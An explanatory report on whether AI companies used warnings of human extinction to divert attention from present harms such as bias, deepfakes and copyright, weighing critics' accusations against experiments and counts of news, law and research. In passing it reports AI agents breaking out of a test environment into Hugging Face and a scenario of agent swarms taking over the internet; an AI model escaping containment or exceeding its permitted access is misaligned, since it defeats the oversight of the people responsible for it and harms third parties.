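# Whether technology companies deliberately diverted public attention from the harms of AI

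## What are the companies accused of, and what would make it deliberate?

Since the spring of 2023, critics of the artificial intelligence industry have accused its leading companies of talking about human extinction to keep the public and lawmakers from dealing with the harm AI systems already cause. The companies they mean are usually OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. The heads of all three have publicly warned that AI might end in catastrophe, and their companies have kept building it. Some critics mean only that talk of extinction uses up attention that other problems need, while others mean that the companies intend this effect.

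Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, deepfakes, unlicensed use of creative work, job loss, surveillance and harm to vulnerable users. For example, facial recognition software can match a police photograph to the wrong person, whom officers then arrest. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests first among existing dangers, ahead of defamation and deepfake pornography. Facial recognition errors also affect some groups more than others. The researchers Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini first documented racial bias in these systems more than five years before the news site Context covered the dispute in June 2023.

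Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed the assumptions behind forecasts of this risk, describe the central worry as a power-seeking system taking control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports a more concrete scenario from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026, he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) could take over the entire internet, at a potential cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The takeover would not by itself kill anyone, but people would lose control of something they depend on. If they could never regain it, the loss would be existential under this definition.

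People on both sides dispute the labels. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that calling discrimination a "near term" problem is inaccurate, because it will be around for the foreseeable future, and that keeping the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it misidentifies. The two topics also overlap. Amodei's scenario extrapolates from a real event. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The break-in harmed a company and was also evidence about loss of control, so someone who brings it up is talking about both.

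### From the pause letter to Coxon's resignation

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio signed it, and Bristow and colleagues put the eventual number of signatories at more than 30,000. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published a reply within days. The writers, who had produced a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they objected that its signatories had addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft". They blamed longtermism,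 the view that people in the far future deserve the same moral weight as people alive today.

Early in May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about its dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded on 15 May that experts had warned of AI's existing risks for years, and asked readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions from a United States Senate subcommittee, as the podcast Technically Optimistic recounts. On 30 May, a 22-word statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'* lists Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton and Bengio among the signatories.

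People who make the accusation usually point to this sentence. The March letter had asked the companies to stop doing something, but the May statement, which the companies' own chiefs signed, committed them to nothing in particular.

On the same day, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan granted in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that advances in AI might be raising the odds of disaster, but thought other risks were as important and far more urgent. More replies followed in June. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Context that the doomsday predictions overshadowed harms that researchers had been carefully documenting. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, said that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start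 working on immediately. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute wrote in New Scientist that claims of extinction were redirecting the conversation about responsible AI. Nature also published an editorial stating that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", which Price and Connelly (2023) quote and rebut in *Nature and the Machines*.

The argument intensified again in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year, announced that he was leaving the industry. According to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'*, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above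 10 percent. Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down when others proposed it in 2023, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, but on 12 September he published an essay calling for a slower pace. Altman and Musk said they agreed, and Hassabis called the direction correct. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, four rival labs endorsed slower development within nine hours.

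Critics responded in about two days. On 14 September The Intercept published an article by Natasha Lennard with "distraction" in its headline, and on 16 September Jacobin published one by Richard Seymour that called the warnings a sales pitch. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, had already made the whole accusation in April, before Coxon was known outside the companies.

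### Four strengths of accusation

These critics make claims of quite different strength, though news coverage tends to treat them as one camp. Accepting the mildest claim does not commit a reader to any of the others.

The mildest claim is that talk of extinction distracts. Raji and Aitken said this in June 2023, and so did Whittaker when speaking to Context. Because the claim is about an effect rather than motives, it could be true even if everyone who ever warned of extinction were honest and had no money in AI. Data on attention would support or undermine it. Bristow and colleagues make a related observation, that well-meaning academics and campaigners who talk about existential risk can serve corporate interests without intending to.

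A stronger claim is that talk of existential risk is convenient for the companies. Nature's editors wrote that it "plays into the tech companies' agenda". An essay in Undark suggests that life would be easier for AI firms if the public focused on far-off threats. It predicts that their action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic labs, which would cost far less than undoing the harm AI already does to workers and the environment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes the argument most carefully. She calls guessing at what the executives believe a waste of time and argues that, whatever they believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address" known harms. She also calls the timing suspicious, as several critics did in 2023, which hints at more than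 convenience but doesn't assert it.

It is easy to show that the companies benefit from the story, but this proves little by itself. To show purpose, a critic needs some sign that the companies acted for the sake of that benefit. The third version of the accusation makes this further claim, that the companies exploit the story. An October 2026 essay in Prospect argues that Silicon Valley has "ruthlessly" exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, along with the public's lack of means to question technologists. It adds that the firms have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a similar accusation in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. In his account, politicians in early 2023 were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and laws on these threatened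 profits. By pointing to future risks, the companies could make the current ones look small and present themselves as the only people able to control what they had created.

The fourth and strongest version of the accusation is that the companies planned the diversion in advance. Kayser-Bril allows that the chief executives may have agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, as tobacco executives had agreed on theirs seventy years earlier. He thinks it more likely that they saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead with it.

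Two of the scientists who spoke to Vice in May 2023 come closer to alleging intent. Sasha Luccioni, then of Hugging Face, saw the extinction statement as a way for companies like OpenAI "to control the narrative" and move attention away from data consent and the legality of their systems. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought it looked like a "media stunt" to fix everyone's attention on science fiction, and a stunt takes some planning. Both hedged, Luccioni with "I see this as" and Bender with "looks to me like" and "would seem to". They were interpreting a public act from outside, and neither claimed to know what anyone at OpenAI had decided.

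Narayanan's position is harder to classify. Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go Wrong* reproduces his response to the March letter, in which he called the long-term concerns valid but said they had been "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". "Strategically" and "to divert" ascribe a purpose, so he was claiming much more than that the concerns had distracted people. But he did not say who had deployed them, and the letter he was answering came from a nonprofit that wanted the labs to halt. Two months later, writing with Lazar and Howard, he emphasized a different charge, that the industry leaders who had signed the statement were proposing rules that would cement their own power.

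Whittaker's language moved the other way, toward a much more serious charge. In May 2023, in an interview carried by Fast Company Middle East, she compared the fear of AI to children telling ghost stories until suddenly everybody is terrified. That comparison doesn't accuse anyone of deception, because the children frighten themselves. In June she repeated the image but said that somebody was using the ghost story to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation needs to solve.

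### What makes a diversion deliberate

Deliberate diversion means promoting one topic in order to draw attention away from another. Four things have to be true before a company has done it with success:

1. The company knew of the harm.
2. It promoted another topic.
3. It did so in order to draw attention away from the harm.
4. Attention moved.

A company has attempted a diversion if knowledge, promotion and purpose are all present, and the attempt succeeds if attention moves as a result. A company that talked about extinction to distract from a scandal would have acted deliberately even if reporters kept writing about the scandal, and a critic would be right to call its behaviour dishonest. So we cannot tell whether the companies tried to divert attention from present harms from the fact alone that this attention held up or collapsed.

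A company's knowledge of a harm is often the easiest part to establish. The company knows about the harm if an artist sues it over its training data or a researcher publishes a study of bias in its product. If only its own staff have measured the harm, outsiders would need documents or witnesses to show that it knew. Promotion is also mostly on the public record, but it varies in degree. An executive who signs a statement about extinction does more to promote the topic than one who answers a reporter's question about it, and one who pays for a campaign does more still.

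Purpose is the hardest part to establish. A useful test is to imagine that the harm did not exist. If OpenAI had faced no complaints about copyright in May 2023, would Altman still have signed? If so, he did not sign to draw attention away from copyright, even if he noticed that result and liked it. Philosophers distinguish between what a person intends and what a person merely foresees, and much of the dispute over AI concerns that distinction. A chief executive who gives a frightening interview out of fear may foresee that it will push a lawsuit off the front page, and be glad of it, without deliberately diverting attention.

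Incidental distraction occurs when promoting one topic draws attention away from another without anyone intending that effect. It usually happens through crowding out, in which one topic displaces another because attention, news space or legislative time is limited. Both are part of agenda-setting, which is influence over which topics people discuss rather than what they conclude about them. A company that got newspapers to debate extinction would have set the agenda even if it persuaded no reader that extinction was likely.

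The four conditions don't depend on whether AI could cause extinction. A person can divert attention with a true warning as well as a false one, and Narayanan calls the concerns valid but their use strategic. Critics do not always separate the two questions. Many argue that talk of extinction must have some other motive largely because they think extinction is a fantasy. Bristow and colleagues think the disagreement over how likely runaway AI is underlies many others, and affects how ready each side is to assume the other speaks in good faith. Unlike people who find the danger plausible, those who find it absurd will look for a hidden reason why clever people say they fear it.

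A person's politics do not determine which of these they will be. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, a left-wing magazine critical of Silicon Valley, argued that the hacking incidents of summer 2026 were reason both to be afraid and to regulate the companies aggressively.

### Five other explanations

If the companies did not set out to divert attention, something else must explain why their leaders talk about extinction and why so much of the press reports it. Five explanations recur, and several can be true at once.

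The people giving these warnings may mean them. Coxon said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives tone down their language for the press while voicing fear in private. A publicity campaign would produce the reverse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior the employee, the greater the concern. Both are insiders describing colleagues, so they are better placed to judge than outside critics but less detached. The belief extends beyond the companies. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which predates the 2023 letters, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or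 something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control.

Lazar and colleagues had already raised an objection to this in 2023. They argued that if the industry leaders who signed thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments. Since the leaders had not, they presumably thought the danger was remote, in which case it could not be so urgent. Three years later, Coxon answered that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes and carry on because they expect any rival who got there first to behave worse. People who reason this way can still be frightened, even if the reasoning is self-serving, as Coxon more or less found it.

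The hype explanation is that companies stress danger because it makes their product look powerful. According to the summary of Seymour's Jacobin article, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), insiders who warn of extinction are really calling their own work "maximally important" and worthy of unprecedented investment. Critics often combine hype with diversion, as Seymour does when he also calls the extinction story a distraction. Bender told Vice that the May 2023 statement seemed to serve both purposes. The Undark essay treats them as separate reasons, which is better because a company with no harms to hide would have just as much to gain from looking powerful.

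Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that warnings about AI's dangers were a massive failure as marketing. In September 2026, AI was already unpopular in the United States, politicians were using the warnings to call for pauses, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Jacobin's editors wrote in a caption that years of such talk had not hurt business, while Lennard had noted two days earlier that AI stocks were falling amid the latest round. Both may be right, since they describe different periods. Talk of danger could flatter a company in 2023, when the danger sounded distant, but not in 2026, when it came with proposals to halt the company's work.

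Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. In this account, companies talk about extinction to persuade lawmakers to pass such rules. Techdirt compared this with the aftermath of Facebook's privacy scandals, when the public demanded action and the remedies gave Facebook more control over people's data. By analogy, fear of runaway AI would lead to rules that leave the technology to a few supposedly trustworthy firms and shut out everyone else. Bristow and colleagues list the possible gains: executives dominate the discussion of what to regulate, costly requirements hold back smaller competitors, and a company can appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules on ordinary products that pose no risk of extinction.

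That last gain comes very close to diversion. If a company asks for a law on extinction risk because it hopes lawmakers will have no time for a law on copyright, it is doing both things at once. If it asks for the law to burden a smaller rival, it has done something wrong, but it has not tried to hide any harm and would not mind if the public kept worrying about deepfakes.

Companies could also have made opportunistic use of an existing story, in which machines turn on their makers. Prospect traces it through Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* of 1818 and a Czech play of 1920 in which factory-made robots wipe out humanity. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought a philosophical version to a wide readership in 2014, so an executive in 2023 did not have to invent one. Kayser-Bril considers this account likelier, but whether it counts as deliberate diversion depends on the executive's purpose.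 Using the story to win a seat at a summit would be merely opportunistic, while using it to get a senator off the subject of stolen books would fully meet the purpose condition, even without a meeting at a hotel or a written plan.

The last explanation is that journalists and editors choose what gets attention, whatever the companies' motives. Kayser-Bril himself suspects that reporters and politicians found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. Bristow and colleagues point out that dramatic predictions bring in readers and revenue, and that audiences tend to think pessimists are intelligent and optimists naive. Bender complained to Prospect that news outlets readily believe industry insiders when choosing experts, but class critics as sceptics. The essay gives an example from the BBC programme Newsnight. When Hinton said on air that a better than 10 percent chance of extinction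 was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." This kind of selection would amplify honest and cynical warnings equally, and it could crowd out coverage of present harms even if executives discussed them alongside extinction.

Most of what the companies do in public fits more than one explanation. One way to compare two explanations is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one is true than if the other is. Suppose that a chief executive trying to divert attention would sign an extinction statement nine times in ten, and that a sincerely frightened one would be just as likely to sign. The ratio is then 1, and an observer can't tell from the signature which kind of executive signed. Now suppose that someone finds a memo in which the company's lobbyist recommends bringing up extinction whenever a senator asks about copyright.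 Diversion would occasionally produce such a memo, but sincere belief alone hardly ever would, so the ratio is high and the memo would be stronger evidence of diversion than a great many signatures.

### Mixed motives and divided companies

An executive who warns that AI could end the world can sincerely fear that outcome, enjoy the investment that the prospect attracts, and be relieved that interviewers have stopped asking where the training data came from. There may be no answer to which of these was the real motive, so it is more useful to ask whether the wish to divert attention led the executive to speak more often, speak to different people, or leave something out.

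Put that way, sincere belief is no defence against the charge of strategic use. Suppose everyone on an AI company's policy team thinks extinction is likely. A legislature calls the company to a hearing on the unlicensed use of books, and the team decides to open with ten minutes on extinction to leave only five for the books. The testimony would be honest, but the team would still be deliberately diverting attention. Conversely, someone who doesn't believe in the risk but talks it up only to raise money, without thinking about copyright, is not deliberately diverting attention from anything.

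People within a company can also differ in their beliefs and motives. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's had and went ahead regardless. Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity. A safety researcher's fear is weak evidence about the people who draft a company's letters to Congress, who may have different concerns, just as one lobbyist's cynicism would not show that the chief executive is a fraud. Whether "the company" meant to divert attention depends on the intentions of whoever decided what it would say in public. Employees who speak out also have interests of their own. Big Technology notes that a former insider with a warning can expect podcast invitations, book deals and job offers, though it does not think this discredits what they say.

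The companies also differ from one another. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that when Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Meta had also taken a different position in November 2023, when Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions must not crowd out "proximate challenges". In June of that year Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, had called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's time. Both executives were making the critics' own argument. Meta had plenty of present harms to answer for, so if talk of extinction protects a company from scrutiny, either Clegg was arguing against his employer's interest or Meta judged that such talk would do it more harm than good. Anyone who accuses "the tech companies" in general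 has to explain why some of them would not join in.

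## Did attention to present harms fall when talk of extinction rose?

Researchers don't need to know anyone's motives to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. So far, the evidence counts against a general fall in attention to those harms. News coverage of AI's dangers deals with jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination far more often than with extinction. US federal documents on AI mention discrimination more than twice as often as AI that pursues its own goals, and research on AI ethics has grown. But lawmakers pay little attention to environmental damage or harm to workers, and nobody knows how much attention any of these harms would have received without the extinction warnings of 2023.

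### The distraction argument, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of the argument from the popular media and restates them as explicit premises. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 pause letter, so the group has a stake in the debate, but readers can check the paper's reasoning.

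The argument starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist one day.

The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. Together, the two premises imply that it does distract from them.

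Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would pull attention away from present harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of existential risk. They accept that executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but reply that executives have long been prominent in debates about other industries, and that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement.

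They find little evidence that companies steer public discussion toward the future. One of their examples is that in February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini image generator "unacceptable". This example is weak evidence, because any chief executive has to respond to a scandal over the company's own product, even if he would rather discuss something else.

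On legislation, they point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Later events have weakened that example. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites 2025 documents from the governors of California and New York as signs that policy is moving away from harms to the public and toward preventing catastrophe.

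Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always zero-sum, since worry about one large danger can lead people to look harder at the many routes to it. They accept that some priorities do compete. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudiced text from training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover may think that effort useless. Overall, they judge the distraction claims "largely unsupported".

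Even if they are right about all four effects, the conclusion could still be true. Many critics argue instead that talk of extinction simply crowds out attention to present harms, a claim that doesn't depend on hype or on what executives say about regulating themselves. Testing it requires measuring attention.

### What five headlines do to a reader

The most direct test comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.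 The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. They realised that this might confuse how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact together.

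The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. Its last column gives the p-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

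| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
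| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, which suggests that reading about extinction, if anything, made people slightly more worried about present harms. Only the February result remains significant after the correction. The May estimate is a drop of 0.42 points, which is what distraction would produce, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

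The drop did not recur in June. The June p-value before correction was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. A fall as large as May's is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a fall of 0.1 points. The June sample also contained no Britons, who had made up half of the May sample.

People also worried more about present harms to begin with. In June, they rated existential risks well below immediate ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact.

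The paper's title is stronger than its results, which show no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

These experiments measured concern, which is not quite the same as attention. The questionnaire asked people to rate the present harms, and someone who had not thought about algorithmic bias for a year could still have given it a nine. Because the control group read nothing, the extinction headlines did not take the place of any other story. In a newspaper they would have, since an editor who leads with extinction has to move another story off the front page. The experiments also can't show the effect of three years of such headlines, because participants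 read only five in one sitting.

The participants were also ordinary members of the public, and the experiments did not ask them to assign reporters, schedule hearings or approve grants. So the results bear on the conditional premise only as it applies to how individual readers think. They don't show what happens in newsrooms, legislatures and foundations.

Other evidence also suggests that extinction concerns the public less than some other AI risks do. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least. This is reassuring if people see both kinds of message, but less so if a story about extinction replaces one about jobs, because the public then misses the story more likely to mobilise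 it.

### The visibility gap

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the dangers that prominent governance initiatives discuss. Their main examples are the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process on rules for AI. They write that both prioritized technical safety and speculative catastrophe, which drew attention away from pressing social problems. Mhairi Aitken, one of the group, had already made the same complaint in New Scientist.

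Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on the harms of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which products like ChatGPT run. They sorted the harms into 14 categories, ranging from discrimination and privacy violations to the exploitation of workers and natural resources. The review shows that there was plenty of evidence of present harm by late 2023. To argue that governments and summits gave these harms too little attention, they rely on examples and on other critics. They did not count how often governments or summits discussed each harm.

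Even a complete count would show a gap at only one moment, so it couldn't show that attention to present harms had fallen. Governments may have neglected the people who label training data just as much in 2021, when hardly any of them were discussing extinction. The paper therefore supports the premise that political leaders concentrate on future AI, at least at international meetings, but it doesn't show that they once gave more attention to present harms.

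### Early indicators from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who looked for numbers within months of the extinction statement. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about existential risk. The review covers five kinds of evidence, and Grunewald treats none of them as conclusive.

Most of the policy evidence suggests that talk of extinction did not distract from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, among many other concerns. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on issues such as deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference. The UK summit was an exception, as three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Its organisers had said that present harms were better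 handled in other international and domestic processes, and Grunewald thinks it natural for a global meeting to discuss global dangers.

Bills and executive orders are weak indicators of what governments went on to do. A member of Congress can introduce a bill with little effort, and a president can rescind an earlier president's executive order, as President Trump did with Biden's.

Google searches followed a similar pattern. Interest in prominent critics, including Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, and in organisations that study present harms mostly held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. Grunewald also fitted a statistical model to estimate how searches for existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics. For ten of them, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. The estimated effect was positive for two (Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns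 against biased AI) and negative for the other two (slightly for "AI ethics" and rather more for copyright).

Critics of the industry also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before, and Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan each had sudden jumps in followers. This is the least useful of the five indicators, because people who publicly attack a widely discussed story will gain an audience from it. Their new followers may have come for the argument about extinction rather than for research on biased software.

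Funding for work on present harms did not fall either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. The same month it gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms, though they did not say over what period. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so the August grants may reflect their views before anyone signed the extinction statement. The figures also come mainly from two funders and don't show how fast funding for work on existential risk was growing.

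Grunewald last compared AI with environmentalism, and said that the few environmentalists who care only about immediate problems, such as habitat loss or overfishing, do complain that climate change absorbs all the attention. Grunewald therefore doubted the argument, made by some people, that nobody accuses campaigners on catastrophic climate change of distracting from those problems and that the accusation makes no more sense for AI. If the comparison shows anything, it slightly favours the critics.

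In 2023 Narayanan said that long-term concerns were being "strategically deployed" to divert attention. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in April 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had come to think so more than a year earlier. He believes the distraction has not occurred, either in individual opinions or in the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the people who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, although they have generally been unwilling to cooperate. None of this shows whether anyone tried to divert attention.

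### Newer counts of news, law and research

News organisations have kept writing about present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 articles that reported negative impacts of AI. Societal risks, chiefly economic harm and deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of these articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent and environmental risks in 1.9 percent.

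These figures are evidence against the premise that AI companies have framed public discussion around the future, because even if the companies tried, most journalists wrote about something else. But the percentages combine almost three years of coverage, so they can't show whether coverage of present harms rose or fell after May 2023. A front-page story about extinction counts the same as a passing mention on an inside page. Allaham and colleagues also couldn't retrieve about three quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls.

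*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) categorizes coverage in six countries differently and gives a less lopsided result. In the United States, 37.3 percent of articles on negative impacts dealt with socioeconomic and environmental harm, 20.2 percent with discrimination and toxic content, and 20 percent with failures and limitations of AI systems. The last category includes both AI that turns against human aims and ordinary unreliability, so at most about 20 percent of the articles dealt with extinction, and the share could have been much lower.

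*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest count for American law. It covers 684 federal documents on AI, proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. The table shows some of the 24 risks in the study, with the number of documents that mention each risk and the number that detail governance measures for it.

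| Risk | Documents mentioning it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Devaluation of human work and creativity | 16 | 0 |

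How prominent existential risk looks in the table depends on which rows count as existential. Few documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, but 123 mention dangerous capabilities, more than mention discrimination. The dangerous capabilities category includes help with weapons and hacking as well as systems that could spread by themselves. Still, privacy and fraud, which are present harms by any definition, each appear in more documents than either dangerous capabilities or discrimination.

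Harms to workers, artists and the environment get very little attention, which fits what Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say about neglected harms. The risks that federal documents mention most are security flaws in AI systems (332 documents), failures of governance (267), unreliable systems (261) and races between developers or states (251). If other concerns have drawn attention away from labour and the environment in Washington, cybersecurity and competition are more likely to have done so than extinction. Another explanation, suggested by Hung and colleagues, is that risks get more coverage when they fit a category regulators already know, as privacy does.

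Their count leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, though these may also protect people from discrimination or fraud. It gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and it relies on a language model's classifications. It also reports only totals for the six years combined, so, like the news studies, it can't show change over time.

Other evidence suggests the same. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, finds that they describe risks in narrow technical terms, overlook the low-paid workers who label data, and scarcely mention AI's environmental costs. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), AI safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of governance, and much of that work concerns technical safeguards. Only 27 percent of countries have any framework on AI's environmental effects, and most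 of those frameworks are not binding.

Lawmakers can also pay attention to a harm without doing much about it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) covers state documents that readily name victims and harms, such as algorithmic errors in housing, hiring and credit, but say less about how to complain or get a mistake corrected. None of the instruments in force gave a person harmed by a state agency's AI a specific right to learn that it had been used or to challenge its role. A critic who wants remedies could reasonably find this more troubling than a fall in how often harms are mentioned.

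Existential risk is most prominent in the companies' own safety policies. Silva notes that these mostly focus on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and that most contain nothing that would make a company act when its model discriminates. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post that scores governance documents by how seriously they treat each risk, gives alignment and control the highest average of any category. That average is still barely high enough to count as a mention, though Anthropic's policy scores more than twice as high.

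The balance has shifted most in research. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research, which includes work on making AI follow human intentions and on preventing misuse, grew from 0.5 percent of papers to 6.4 percent and overtook ethics. Only 11 percent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, so most of the new safety work has not been about present harms.

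Research on present harms did not shrink. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent. *Whose fairness?* (2026) records slow growth in research on bias up to 2021 and a sharp rise in 2022 and 2023, when extinction became a public topic. Some of those papers must have been under way before the warnings about extinction, so the rise does not show that researchers ignored the warnings.

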